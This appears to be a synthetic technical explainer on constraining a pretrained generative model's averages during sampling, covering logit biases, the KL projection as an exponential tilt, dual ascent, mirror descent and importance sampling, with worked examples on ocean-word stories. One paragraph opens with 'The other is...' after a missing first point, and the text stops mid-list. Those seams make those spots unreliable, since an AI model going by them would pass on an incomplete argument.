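# Holding a pretrained generative model to average constraints while it samples: Lagrange multipliers, logit biases and the KL projection

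## What is a constraint on an average, and why impose it during sampling?

A generative model produces text, molecules or playlists by drawing them at random from a probability distribution learned from examples. People who use such a model often want some property to appear more or less frequently than it does by default. One way to do this is to leave the model unchanged and change how samples are drawn from it.

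In *Primal-Dual Guided Decoding for Constrained Discrete Diffusion*, Tomasi, Moor and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on 50,000 short children's stories, then tried to make it use more ocean words. They listed 18 such words, including *ocean*, *whale* and *dolphin*, and set a target of at least ten per story on average. Without this constraint, the model averages 0.3 per story, and about one story in 200 reaches ten. Stories run to 256 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so ocean words have to go from roughly one token in 850 to one in 26. The model can write *whale* but gives it a low probability nearly everywhere, and the method adjusts those probabilities.

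### From logits to text

For each position it has to fill, a language model computes one number per token in its vocabulary, which for the story model means 8,192 numbers. These numbers are the logits, and a higher logit means a likelier token. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities p:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)

The exponential makes every entry positive, and the division makes the entries sum to one. The sampler, the code that turns the model's output into text, then draws a token at random with these probabilities.

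Take a vocabulary of three tokens, with logits of 2 for *garden*, 1 for *house* and −1 for *whale*. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 71%, 26% and 3.5%. Now add 2 to the logit of *whale* before applying softmax. Its probability rises to 21%, while *garden* and *house* drop to 58% and 21%. The ratio of *garden* to *house* is the same as before, about 2.7 to 1, because the addition touched neither of them. A number added in this way is a logit bias. A bias of 2 multiplies a token's odds against each unbiased token by exp(2), about 7.4, and a bias of minus infinity removes the token altogether. (Logits and log-probabilities differ by a constant that is the same for every token and cancels in the division, so the sampler can add the bias to either.)

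How these single draws form a sequence depends on the kind of model. Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they generate one token at a time from left to right. *Continuous diffusion language models* (Dieleman, 2026) describes every step as the same small task of predicting a token from the tokens before it. When an autoregressive sampler reaches the fortieth token, the first thirty-nine are fixed and no later tokens exist yet.

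The story model is a masked diffusion model, a less common type. Tomasi and colleagues build on the version in *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Sahoo, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2024). Generation starts from a sequence consisting only of mask symbols. At each step the network reads the whole sequence and outputs a probability distribution for every position still masked, and the sampler fills some of those positions. Sahoo and colleagues' sampler picks these positions at random, while the one in *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Min and colleagues, 2026) picks those where the network's prediction is most confident. With either sampler, the last word of a story may be filled in before the first, and a prediction can use context from both sides.

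Filling several positions at once makes sampling faster. DiffusionGemma, a recent open-weight diffusion model, works on blocks of 256 tokens and produces around 20 tokens per run of the network (Thakoor, 2026, *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*). But tokens drawn in the same step are independent given what was already there, as *Twist, Don't Tilt* (2026) states for masked models. If three positions are filled together, the chance of an ocean word at one of them is the same whether or not the other two get ocean words, and the sampler can only count the ocean words after the step.

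In the basic masked model, a revealed token also cannot change later, which *IDLM* (2026) contrasts with uniform diffusion, where it can. Some masked models loosen this rule. *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (2026) distinguishes remasking, which returns a filled position to the mask so that a later step can fill it again, from revision, which overwrites the token directly. LLaDA2.1 uses revision. *Remask, Don't Replace* (2026) describes how it re-scores the visible tokens after each filling step and replaces one when a different token ranks first with high enough probability. Tomasi and colleagues assume the strict form, with no revisions, so if the first hundred positions filled in a story are about gardens and kittens, whales can appear only in the remaining 156.

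### A rule, a threshold, an average

Requirements on a model's output come in quite different strengths, and it is easy to run them together.

Chemists often have models write molecules as SMILES strings, which represent a molecule as a single line of characters. Every string has to be syntactically valid, since one with an unclosed bracket describes no molecule. This is a hard rule, so a good average doesn't make up for a broken output. Such rules can often be enforced locally. An autoregressive sampler can determine from the string so far which characters would make a valid ending impossible, and add a bias of minus infinity to their logits. A rule that requires a certain token at one position is even easier to enforce, at least for a diffusion model, because the sampler can insert that token at the start of sampling and let the model fill in around it.

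The same chemist may want molecules with a molecular weight of at least 350 from a model whose molecules average about 330. This threshold applies to each output, though some failures are usually tolerable. In *Primal-Dual Flow Matching for Sample-Wise Constrained Generation* (Huan, Lu and Aeron, 2026), the user specifies a required rate, say 95%, and the model's outputs must satisfy the condition with at least that probability.

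A constraint on an average applies to a model's outputs collectively. In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) worked with a language model fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies. Only 7.4% of the biographies it generated were about women, and the researchers wanted 50%. No single biography can meet or violate this requirement, since each has only one subject. Khalifa and colleagues call such a condition distributional, and they use "pointwise" for a condition that every output must satisfy.

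Thresholds and averages are both global constraints, meaning that no single token determines whether they are met. A heavy atom early in a molecule helps it reach the threshold of 350 but doesn't guarantee it, and the molecule can still reach 350 without that atom if heavier ones follow. The sampler therefore can't enforce either constraint with a list of forbidden tokens. An average can't be checked from one finished output either, because a story with two ocean words is fine if others have eighteen.

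If every story has at least ten ocean words, the average must be at least ten, but the reverse is not true. Suppose half the stories have twenty ocean words and the other half have none. The average is ten, so the target is met, but half the stories would disappoint a reader who wanted at least ten in each.

Khalifa and colleagues fit all of these requirements into one form by scoring outputs. Give an output 1 if it satisfies some condition and 0 if it does not, and the average score is the share of outputs that satisfy it. Asking for an average of 0.5 then gives the biography target, and asking for 1.0 gives a hard rule. Tomasi and colleagues use a narrower form, in which the score of an output is a sum over its tokens. Each token j has a contribution b(j) of zero or more, and the requirement on the constrained distribution r is

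expected value under r of b(x₁) + b(x₂) + … + b(x_L) ≥ R

where x₁ to x_L are the tokens of the output and R is the target. For the stories, b is 1 for an ocean word and 0 for anything else, and R is 10. For the molecules, b is built from atomic masses. (A contribution may depend on the position as well as on the token.) A ceiling, such as a limit on the expected harm score of a chatbot's replies, has the same shape with the inequality turned round. The sum is what makes token-by-token control possible, because the sampler can read off what each candidate token would add before drawing it. It is also a real restriction. Whether a story has *at least ten* ocean words is a yes-or-no fact about the whole, and it does not split into a sum over words.

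### How far from the original, and at what price

The target alone is easy to meet, since a program could just print *ocean* ten times and stop. Khalifa and colleagues report that earlier attempts to optimise text for a score tended to produce high scores and poor prose, and that researchers often attributed this to models drifting too far from where they started. Open-ended writing has no reference answer to compare with, so the pretrained model, with its weights as they are, serves as the standard of fluency. The aim is to meet the target while staying as close as possible to this base model.

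The usual measure of closeness here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a base model p and a constrained distribution r it is

KL(r ‖ p) = Σₓ r(x) · log( r(x) / p(x) )

with the sum running over all possible outputs x. In words, it is the average, over outputs drawn from r, of the log of how much likelier r makes an output than p does. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

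If we consider only whether the subject of a biography is a woman, the base model has probabilities 0.074 and 0.926, and the target has 0.5 and 0.5. The divergence is 0.5 · log(0.5/0.074) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.926), or about 0.65 with natural logarithms. With a target of 20% women, it would be only 0.08. Raising the share to 50% therefore moves it about 3.4 times as far as raising it to 20%, but produces about eight times the divergence.

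The divergence is 0.65 only if the biographies of women keep their probabilities relative to one another, and the other biographies keep theirs. A model could also meet the 50% target exactly by repeating a single biography of a woman, word for word, in half of its samples. If the base model gave that text a probability of one in a billion, the divergence would be about 9.7. The increase reflects the loss of variety, which the target doesn't measure.

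The KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. For the same biographies, KL(p ‖ r) is 0.43. More importantly, KL(r ‖ p) is infinite if r can produce something that p gives zero probability, so a method that keeps it small cannot produce outputs the base model never would. Huan and colleagues minimise the divergence in the opposite order, with the training data first, so it is infinite if the new model gives zero probability to something in the data.

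Closeness and the target pull against each other, and a Lagrange multiplier is the standard device for trading them off. The lecture notes *Lagrange Duality* explain the idea as replacing a hard constraint with a price on violating it. Instead of forbidding distributions that miss the target, charge them for the miss, and look for the r that makes this total smallest:

KL(r ‖ p) + λ · (R − expected contribution under r)

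The multiplier λ, which is zero or higher, is the penalty for each unit of shortfall. In the ocean task, λ = 0.5 means that one more expected ocean word justifies up to 0.5 of extra divergence. At λ = 0 a shortfall adds no penalty, so the distribution with the lowest total of divergence and penalty is the base model itself. This is the right answer whenever the base model already meets the target. If it does not, raising λ shifts the lowest-total distribution towards more ocean words until the average just reaches ten. With several constraints, each has its own multiplier.

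The best response to a given price λ is an exponential tilt of the base model. For a single draw, the sampler applies this tilt by adding λ times b, the token's contribution, to each token's logit. In the earlier example, *whale* had a contribution of 1 and the price was 2, so its logit rose by 2. SPDD, the method of Tomasi and colleagues, also changes the price as the story is generated, raising it when ocean words are behind target and lowering it as they catch up.

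### Why do it while sampling

The obvious alternative is training, which Khalifa and colleagues used. They first worked out the multipliers for their constraints, then trained a new set of weights to imitate the resulting distribution. This produces an ordinary language model that has the new behaviour built in and needs no special sampler. But different constraints require more training, so someone who next wants 40% of the biographies to be about artists has to train again.

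A bias applied during sampling needs no retraining. Tomasi and colleagues also need no second model to judge the output, only a table of each token's contribution, and the target is a number that can change with every request. They also apply the method to playlists, where the sampler keeps the first 20 tracks of a listening session and fills in another 30 from a chosen subgenre. The next listener will want a different subgenre, possibly a second later, so training a model for each request would be impractical.

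The other reason to impose the constraint during sampling is that a company serving a large model typically runs the same weights for many customers, so retraining them for sea stories would change every customer's text. A logit bias applies only to its own request, so one customer can have an ocean target, another a strict limit on harm scores, and a third the unmodified base model. However, the sampler has to make the correction again for every output and choose early tokens before the rest of the sequence is known. A demanding target also reduces the base model's fluency or variety, and there is no guarantee that any particular output will meet the target.

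## Which distribution meets the constraint while staying closest to the base model?

The KL projection is the distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the base model among all distributions over stories that average ten ocean words. A short proof shows that it is an exponential tilt of the base model.

Write b(x) for the total contribution of a whole output x, which is the sum of its tokens' contributions. Assume for now that the base model gives every output some probability, however small, as a softmax does. The problem is then

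minimise KL(r ‖ p)

subject to Σₓ r(x) · b(x) ≥ R and Σₓ r(x) = 1

If the base model p already averages R or more, the best r is p itself, with a divergence of zero. Otherwise the best r averages exactly R, because any r with a higher average could be mixed with a little of p to reduce the divergence while still meeting the constraint.

### Deriving the tilt

Write the divergence out as a sum, attach the multiplier λ to the target as a price, and attach a second multiplier ν to the requirement that the probabilities sum to one:

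Σₓ r(x) · log( r(x) / p(x) ) + λ · (R − Σₓ r(x) · b(x)) + ν · (Σₓ r(x) − 1)

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each r(x) is zero:

log( r(x) / p(x) ) + 1 − λ · b(x) + ν = 0

Solving for r(x) gives

r(x) = p(x) · exp(λ · b(x)) · exp(−1 − ν)

The last factor is the same for every output, so all it does is make the probabilities sum to one. Writing it as 1/Z gives the exponential tilt:

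r(x) = p(x) · exp(λ · b(x)) / Z(λ), where Z(λ) = Σₓ p(x) · exp(λ · b(x))

So the recipe is to multiply each output's base probability by exp(λ) once for every unit of contribution, then renormalise.

A zero derivative only identifies a candidate. To prove that the candidate wins, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare it with every rival at once. (They work on images: p is the distribution of natural images, and b is how strongly an image activates some feature inside a vision model. The mathematics is the same.) Take any distribution q at all. From the formula for r,

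log( q(x) / r(x) ) = log( q(x) / p(x) ) − λ · b(x) + log Z(λ)

Average both sides over outputs drawn from q and rearrange:

KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ r) + λ · (average of b under q) − log Z(λ)

Now choose λ so that r averages exactly R. Putting q = r makes the first term on the right vanish, which leaves the cost of the projection:

KL(r ‖ p) = λ · R − log Z(λ)

Subtracting this line from the one before gives

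KL(q ‖ p) = KL(r ‖ p) + KL(q ‖ r) + λ · (average of b under q − R)

If q meets the constraint, the last term is zero or positive. The middle term is positive unless q and r are the same distribution. So every other distribution that meets the constraint is farther from the base model than r is.

This proof needs a λ that brings the average to exactly R. *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints* (Smith, Diamant and Trippe, 2025) states that a finite λ exists when the target R lies strictly inside the range of averages that distributions built from the base model's outputs can reach. For stories of 256 tokens, that range runs from 0 to 256 ocean words. A target of ten is well inside it, but a target of 256 is on the edge and would need an infinite λ.

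### The Pythagorean identity

When q also averages exactly R, the last term disappears:

KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ r) + KL(r ‖ p)

This is the Pythagorean identity. In ordinary geometry, the nearest point on a plane to a point p above it is the foot r of the perpendicular from p. For any other point q on the plane, the squared distance from q to p is the squared distance from q to r plus the squared distance from r to p. *Information Theory and Statistics* (Csiszár and Shields, 2004) treats KL divergence as an analogue of squared distance in this sense, so the closest compliant distribution is called a "projection". The analogy is imperfect because swapping the arguments of a KL divergence generally changes its value.

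Khalifa and colleagues base their method on a theorem they take from Csiszár and Shields. It covers a finite set of outputs and any number of properties b₁ to bₖ, each with an exact target for its average. If at least one distribution meets all the targets, then exactly one of those that do is closest to the base model, and it has the form

r(x) ∝ p(x) · 1[x ∈ S] · exp(λ₁ · b₁(x) + … + λₖ · bₖ(x))

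where ∝ means "equal up to renormalisation". The Pythagorean identity holds for every distribution that meets the targets. The multipliers here can be negative, because an exact target may require less of a property as well as more. A floor such as "at least ten" only ever pushes upwards, so its multiplier is never below zero.

The new factor, 1[x ∈ S], is 1 if x belongs to the set S and 0 otherwise. S contains every output that at least one compliant distribution can produce. Usually S contains every output, so the factor has no effect. But suppose a property scores outputs 0 or 1 and the target average is 1. Then no compliant distribution can produce an output that scores 0, so S excludes those outputs. An ordinary tilt with finite multipliers can't reduce a probability to zero, although by the same theorem it can get arbitrarily close.

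Khalifa and colleagues present their problem as a generalisation of the maximum entropy principle, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes published in 1957. Jaynes asked which distribution to assume when only a few averages are known, and chose the one with the greatest entropy, which assumes as little as possible beyond those averages. Maximising entropy is the same as minimising the KL divergence from a uniform distribution, so Jaynes's problem is the present one with a base model that gives every output equal probability. A uniform base over strings of tokens would produce gibberish, so a pretrained model replaces it to make the output readable.

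### A worked example: from 20% to 50%

Suppose a model can write only four stories, two of them about the sea. The sea stories have a combined probability of 0.2, and the target is 0.5. Let b be 1 for a sea story and 0 for the others.

The odds of a sea story have to rise from 0.2/0.8 = 1/4 to 1. The tilt multiplies these odds by exp(λ), so exp(λ) = 4 and λ = ln 4 ≈ 1.386.

| Story | Base probability | After multiplying by exp(λb) | After dividing by Z = 1.6 |
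|---|---|---|---|
| Whale | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.3750 |
| Lighthouse | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.1250 |
| Garden | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.3125 |
| Kitten | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.1875 |

The formula λ · R − log Z gives a KL divergence of 1.386 · 0.5 − log 1.6 = 0.693 − 0.470 = 0.223 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The definition of the divergence gives the same value, 0.5 · log(0.5/0.2) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.8) = 0.223.

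A rival distribution that leaves the lighthouse story at 0.05 and gives the whale story 0.45 also meets the target, but its divergence from the base model is 0.259. The extra 0.036 is exactly its divergence from the tilt, by the Pythagorean identity. If sea stories overshoot the target and make up 60%, but otherwise keep their relative odds, the divergence rises to 0.382. This is the sum of the original 0.223, 0.020 for the divergence from the tilt, and 0.139 for the overshoot, which is λ times 0.1. The multiplier is also the rate at which the minimum divergence rises with the target. Near 50%, each further percentage point adds about 0.014 nats.

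For yes-or-no properties like this one, λ is exactly the increase in the log-odds. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) proves this in a study of how far language models follow hints, such as a remark that the user's dog prefers answer C. The study also fits tilts towards the hinted answer and uses the Pythagorean identity to measure how much of the total shift in the models' answers the tilts explain. Because the divergences add up, the explained part can be given as a simple fraction of the total.

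### What closeness preserves

For any two outputs x and y, the tilt gives

r(x) / r(y) = p(x) / p(y) · exp(λ · (b(x) − b(y)))

If x and y have equal contributions, the exponential is 1 and their relative odds don't change. In the example, the whale story is three times as likely as the lighthouse story both before and after. Similarly, if two real stories have ten ocean words each, and one is a thousand times more likely under the base model because the other is ungrammatical, it is also a thousand times more likely under the tilted model. One could sample from the tilted model by first drawing a number of ocean words from a shifted distribution, then drawing a story from the base model's stories with that number. The tilt therefore preserves everything the base model has learned about how to write a story with a given number of ocean words.

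Closeness also limits how much any other property can change. Zhou and colleagues show this with Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the total variation distance, the largest change in any event's probability between two distributions, by the square root of half the KL divergence. Here the divergence is 0.223, so the share of stories with any other feature, such as a sad ending, can't move by more than about 33 percentage points. The true maximum is 30 points, the change in the share of sea stories itself, so the bound is fairly tight. It is much less useful for demanding targets, since it exceeds 1 and excludes nothing once the divergence is above 2.

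Reweighting the base model p by exp(λ · b(x)) can't add outputs that p never produces, because their probability stays zero for any λ. If every output p can produce scores below R, every distribution that meets the constraint has infinite KL divergence from p, and the problem has no solution.

The other is quality where the base model's own quality is poor, and I would expect this to cause more trouble in practice.

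If a third of the base model's stories are garbled at every count of ten or more ocean words, a third of the tilted model's stories at those counts will be garbled too. The tilt can even make garbled stories more common overall, because it multiplies a story's relative probability by the same factor for each additional ocean word. With λ = 0.5, a story with thirty ocean words gains a factor of exp(10), about 22,000, over a story with ten. A fault that makes the base model repeat *sea* thirty times might therefore be too rare to notice before tilting but common afterward.

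The theorem also applies to whole outputs. It fixes the ratio of any two outputs' probabilities but provides no way of drawing samples. Tomasi and colleagues apply the same formula to one token at a time, which only approximates the theorem's distribution over whole outputs.

### Why the direction of the divergence matters

KL(p ‖ r) also measures closeness, but swapping the arguments changes the problem considerably. Suppose the base model never writes about the sea and the target is 50% sea stories. KL(r ‖ p) is infinite for every compliant r, which correctly reflects that the base model can't meet the target. KL(p ‖ r) is only log 2, or 0.69, for any r that follows the base model half the time and produces sea outputs the other half, even if those outputs are gibberish. Csiszár and Shields note that the minimiser of KL(p ‖ r) may not be unique when the compliant distributions can produce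 outputs that p can't.

A hard rule, such as one against unclosed brackets, forces r to give zero probability to strings that the base model sometimes produces. KL(p ‖ r) is then infinite for every r that follows the rule. Dropping those strings does not make KL(r ‖ p) infinite.

Even where both directions have a solution, the solutions usually differ. Suppose 60% of outputs have no ocean words, 30% have one and 10% have two, so the average is 0.5, and the target is 1. The exponential tilt changes the shares to about 31%, 38% and 31%, while minimising KL(p ‖ r) gives 35%, 30% and 35%. The tilt multiplies p(x) by an exponential, whereas the other solution divides it by c − λ · b(x), for some constant c. The two agree for a yes-or-no property. The tilt is also more practical because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the weight on a whole story splits into one factor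 per word, and each factor can become a logit bias. The weight 1/(c − λ · b(x)) doesn't split in this way.

The names for the two directions are often confused. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) follows the usual convention, which calls KL(r ‖ p) the reverse divergence when p is fixed and r is optimised, but Khalifa and colleagues call it "forward" in one of their figures. When r has to come from a family too limited to match its target, the textbook intuition is that minimising the reverse divergence makes r settle on a few likely kinds of output (mode-seeking), while minimising the forward divergence makes r cover them all. The projection may use any distribution, so this contrast need not apply to it.

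The tilt itself can still reduce variety, even when the optimisation is perfect. It is also the distribution that maximises the average of λ · b minus the KL divergence from p, the standard objective for training a model on a reward while penalising drift. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that with a weak penalty, which corresponds to a large λ, both directions of the KL divergence tend to define targets that concentrate probability.

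### Several constraints

When several properties are constrained, the exponent is a sum, so their biases add. If *whale* counts towards both an ocean target and an animal target, its logit rises by λ₁ + λ₂. For a ceiling, such as a limit on expected harm, the bias is instead −λ times the contribution.

But the multipliers depend on one another. Suppose 10% of base stories feature both the sea and an animal, 10% only the sea, 10% only an animal, and 70% neither, so each property appears in 20% of stories. Raising only the sea to 50% takes a factor of 4, as before, and also raises animals to 31%, because the two often occur together. An animal target of 30% would then already be met, so its multiplier would be zero. If both targets are 50%, each property needs a factor of only 2.65.

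Khalifa and colleagues show that one can add exact targets in stages. Projecting the base model onto the first target, then projecting the result onto both, gives the same distribution as projecting onto both at once. The first multipliers may have to change in the second stage, although the paper says they carry over directly. Here the sea factor has to fall from 4 to 2.65 when the animal target is added. With floors in place of exact targets, staged projection can give the wrong distribution. The second stage can only raise the factors, so it would leave the sea factor at 4, and 58% of the stories would feature the sea. Solving for all the multipliers together is safer.

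The closest distribution is always unique, but more than one set of multipliers may produce it. If one constraint repeats another, any split of the bias between them gives the same distribution, so Smith and colleagues assume that no constraint is redundant when they solve for the multipliers.

### Hard rules as a limit

Return to the property with a base probability of 0.2 and raise the target towards 100%.

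| Required share | exp(λ) | λ | KL cost in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 1.39 | 0.22 |
| 80% | 16 | 2.77 | 0.83 |
| 99% | 396 | 5.98 | 1.54 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite | 1.61 |

The multiplier grows without limit, but the KL divergence from the base model levels off at −log 0.2, or 1.61. In the limit, the tilt removes every output that breaks the rule and rescales the rest, so it equals the base model conditioned on the rule. Zhou and colleagues prove that this is the closest distribution that always complies, and that its divergence is −log of the base model's probability of complying. When a task combines hard rules with averages, Khalifa and colleagues cap the multipliers that would otherwise grow without limit, and report that this approximates the exact solution well.

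In the ocean task, one in 200 of the base model's stories has at least ten ocean words. Keeping only those stories gives a distribution whose KL divergence from the base model is log 200, or about 5.3 nats. This distribution meets the target because its stories average at least ten ocean words, so the KL projection's divergence can't be larger.

A tilt is at least as close to the base model in KL divergence as a cutoff that achieves the same average. Zhou and colleagues compared the two on an artificial two-dimensional distribution, matching the averages at 5, 6 and 7, and found that the tilt was also closer in total variation distance, which the theorem does not guarantee. The distances were 0.15, 0.31 and 0.51 for the tilt, and 0.20, 0.42 and 0.62 for the cutoff. Adjusting a cutoff also changes the distribution more abruptly. Raising one from ten ocean words to eleven eliminates every story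 with exactly ten, so the KL divergence of the old distribution from the new one is infinite, whereas a small change in λ changes the tilt only slightly.

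## How is the right multiplier found?

In the four-story example, the multiplier of ln 4 came directly from the odds. For a count, such as the number of ocean words, the tilted average depends on the whole distribution of counts, so we have to search for the λ that makes this average equal R.

### The dual function

The price formulation charges each distribution q a total of KL(q ‖ p) + λ · (R − average of b under q). Write r_λ for the exponential tilt with multiplier λ. The proof that the tilt is the closest distribution used an identity that holds for any λ:

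KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ r_λ) + λ · (average of b under q) − log Z(λ)

Substituting this into the total cancels the average of b and leaves KL(q ‖ r_λ) + λR − log Z(λ). Only the first term depends on q, and it is zero when q is the tilt. The lowest total at price λ is therefore

g(λ) = λR − log Z(λ)

This is the dual function. If q meets the target, its penalty is zero or negative, so KL(q ‖ p) is at least g(λ). Every λ ≥ 0 therefore gives a lower bound on the divergence needed to meet the target, and the right λ gives the highest bound. In the four-story example, λ = 1 gives a bound of 0.205 nats, and the true minimum is 0.223.

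To find the slope, recall that Z(λ) = Σₓ p(x) · exp(λ · b(x)). Differentiating multiplies each term by b(x), and dividing the result by Z(λ) gives the average of b under the tilt. Call this the tilted mean, m(λ). Then

g′(λ) = R − m(λ)

g″(λ) = −(variance of b under r_λ)

The slope is the current shortfall. The second line also means that m′(λ) equals the variance, which is never negative, so the tilted mean never falls as λ increases. Unless all outputs have the same contribution, the mean rises strictly and can equal R at only one λ. If the base model already averages more than R, the slope is negative at λ = 0, and zero is the best multiplier allowed.

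### Dual ascent by hand

Dual ascent climbs this curve by repeatedly adding a multiple of the slope:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (R − m(λ)))

The step size η sets how much λ changes for a given shortfall, and the maximum replaces negative values of λ with zero. For the four stories, m(λ) = exp(λ) / (4 + exp(λ)). With η = 2 and λ starting at zero, the search goes as follows.

| Updates made | λ | Tilted mean | Shortfall | Dual function |
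|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.148 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.202 |
| 3 | 1.18 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.218 |

The steps shrink as the shortfall does. Close to the solution, each update multiplies the remaining error in λ by about 1 − η · variance, where the variance is that of the constrained property. A yes-or-no property that holds in 50% of samples has a variance of 0.25, so η = 2 roughly halves the error with each update.

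A larger step size converges faster, up to a point. With η = 10, the first update takes λ from 0 to 3, where sea stories make up 83% of the output. The next update would take λ to −0.34, but clipping resets it to 0, and the cycle repeats forever. Newton's method divides the shortfall by the current variance, so there is no η to choose. Here it gives λ = 1.88, 1.37 and 1.386 in its first three steps, but it can overshoot badly when the starting variance is small.

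### The mirror descent update

The additive update is one member of a family. Write s for the current shortfall and λₖ for the current multiplier. Each member picks the next multiplier as the λ ≥ 0 that maximises

λ · s − (1/η) · D(λ ‖ λₖ)

The first term favors moving up the slope, and the second penalizes the distance moved. If D is half the squared distance, the result is the additive update, clipped at zero.

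Mirror descent allows other distances, known as Bregman divergences. For a convex function h, the Bregman divergence D(λ ‖ λₖ) is the gap at λ between h and the tangent to h at λₖ. Tomasi and colleagues use the negative entropy function h(λ) = λ log λ − λ, whose divergence is

D(λ ‖ λₖ) = λ · log(λ/λₖ) − λ + λₖ

Its derivative is log(λ/λₖ), so the maximum is where s = (1/η) · log(λ/λₖ). Solving for λ gives the mirror descent update:

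λ ← λₖ · exp(η · s)

(The objective printed in their appendix lacks the λ in front of the shortfall. Taken literally, it would leave the multiplier where it was, but the update they derive from it is correct.)

A shortfall now raises λ by a percentage instead of a fixed amount. If λ starts positive, it stays positive and needs no clipping. It can't start at zero, because multiplying zero leaves it at zero. A small starting value also slows the search. On the four stories with η = 2, three updates take λ from 1 to 1.36, close to the answer of 1.386, but from 0.1 they only reach 0.50. The search can also slow down partway through a run. If the target has been exceeded for a long time, λ shrinks to almost nothing and needs many updates to recover.

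Each update scales the multiplier by exp(η · current shortfall), so the current multiplier is the starting value times exp(η · total shortfall so far). SPDD stores only this total shortfall, called the slack.

### Estimating the tilted mean from samples

Both updates need m(λ), which is a sum over every possible output. For stories of 256 tokens from a vocabulary of 8,192, no computer can evaluate it. Khalifa and colleagues estimate it by self-normalised importance sampling, which reweights samples from the base model as if they had come from the tilt:

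1. Draw N outputs x₁ to x_N from the base model.
2. Give each one the weight wⱼ(λ) = exp(λ · b(xⱼ)).
3. Estimate the tilted mean as Σⱼ wⱼ(λ) · b(xⱼ) / Σⱼ wⱼ(λ).
4. Adjust λ by gradient descent until the squared difference between this estimate and the target is below 0.01.

Z isn't needed because the estimate divides by the total weight. The samples don't depend on λ, so the search can reuse one batch for every λ it tries. Suppose 1,000 draws from the four-story model include 200 sea stories. At λ = ln 4 their combined weight is 800, equal to that of the other 800 stories, so the estimate is 50%. If the batch happens to include 220 sea stories instead, the fitted λ is 1.27, and the true share under that tilt is 47%. The stopping rule allows a larger error than this. Its tolerance is a squared difference of 0.01, which is a difference of 0.1, so a search aiming for 50% may stop at 40%.

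The method fails when the tilt favours outputs that the base model rarely produces. A weighted average can't exceed the highest value in the batch. About one base story in 200 has ten or more ocean words, so a batch of 100 stories has a 61% chance of containing none. The estimate then stays below ten for every λ, and the search keeps raising λ indefinitely even though the target is achievable. In a batch of 1,000, about five stories reach ten, and the λ it finds depends heavily on which five they are.

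According to *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015), roughly exp(KL(r ‖ p)) samples are necessary and sufficient for accurate estimation under fairly general conditions. That is about two samples for the biography target, whose KL divergence is 0.65 nats, and at most 200 for the ocean target, whose divergence is at most log 200. Importance sampling is therefore workable for both, given a generous margin above these thresholds. The margin has to be generous because the error can fall slowly. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026), which applies the result to rare events, derives an error term that falls only with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving it takes sixteen times as many samples.

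The exponential becomes too large to be practical when a constraint affects every part of a long output. At 0.1 nats per token, 256 tokens add up to 25.6 nats, and exp(25.6) is about 130 billion.

*Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021), a review, describes two remedies for badly matched samples. One is to truncate the weights so that a few outputs can't dominate. Here, truncation reduces the weight of the outputs that contribute most, which lowers the estimated mean and makes the fitted λ too high. The other is to adapt the distribution that supplies the samples. One could draw a second batch from a sampler that already favours ocean words, and weight each output by the ratio of the desired tilt to that sampler's probability. The weights then have less mismatch to correct, but computing them requires the sampler's probabilities.

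### Fixing the multiplier or updating it

Khalifa and colleagues find λ before generating any constrained output and then keep it fixed. This fits the theorem, in which one multiplier defines the whole distribution. The tilted mean rises with λ, so a binary search also works. LARA, a method for language-model safety, calibrates its multiplier this way.

A fixed multiplier is specific to one base distribution and one way of sampling. A language model has a different base distribution for every prompt, so a story prompt that mentions a harbour needs a smaller λ than one about a kitchen. The λ that is right for reweighting whole outputs may also give a different average when a sampler applies it token by token, so it is safer to calibrate λ on the sampler's own outputs. The proof that the mean rises with λ doesn't cover token-by-token sampling, but one can check whether the mean still rises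 by trying several values.

The alternative is to update λ while sampling. Hadou, Uslu and Ribeiro (2026), in *Constrained Diffusion Models with Primal-Dual Inference*, do this for continuous outputs such as the transmission powers of radio users. A group of samples shares one multiplier per constraint. At each denoising step, the sampler estimates what the finished samples will look like, averages each constraint's violation over the group, and updates its multiplier additively. Early estimates are poor because the samples are still mostly noise, but they prove, under their assumptions, that the influence of early errors on the final multiplier decays geometrically. The multiplier ends up near the optimum, at a distance that depends on the step size and the later errors. Unlike SPDD, the method needs a network trained to accept the multiplier as an input.

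Hadou and colleagues also tested whether updating the multipliers during sampling matters. On a radio network with 200 users, each needing a minimum average data rate, they reran the sampler with the multipliers frozen, first at their final values and then at their average over the run. Both versions had a larger total constraint violation than the version with changing multipliers. They attribute this to changing multipliers producing something like a mixture of tilts. The result is evidence against freezing a multiplier taken from a single run, but weaker evidence against fixed multipliers in general, because neither frozen value was the exact optimum. In the same study, a model trained for one fixed set of multipliers became competitive after much longer training.

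### Spending a budget as requests arrive

The theory behind updating a multiplier during a single run comes from online allocation. For example, an advertiser might have £1,000 to spend over 1,000 auctions, held one at a time. Bidding high early may use up the money before the best auctions, while bidding low may leave some unspent. The ideal multiplier, a price on each pound of budget, depends on auctions that haven't happened yet.

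Lu, Balseiro and Mirrokni (2020), in *Dual Mirror Descent for Online Allocation Problems*, keep a running guess μ at this price. In each round, the algorithm

1. observes a request, with its possible rewards and costs;
2. takes the action with the highest reward minus μ times cost, provided the budget allows it;
3. compares the amount spent with the allowance per round, here £1;
4. raises μ if the spending was above the allowance and lowers it if it was below.

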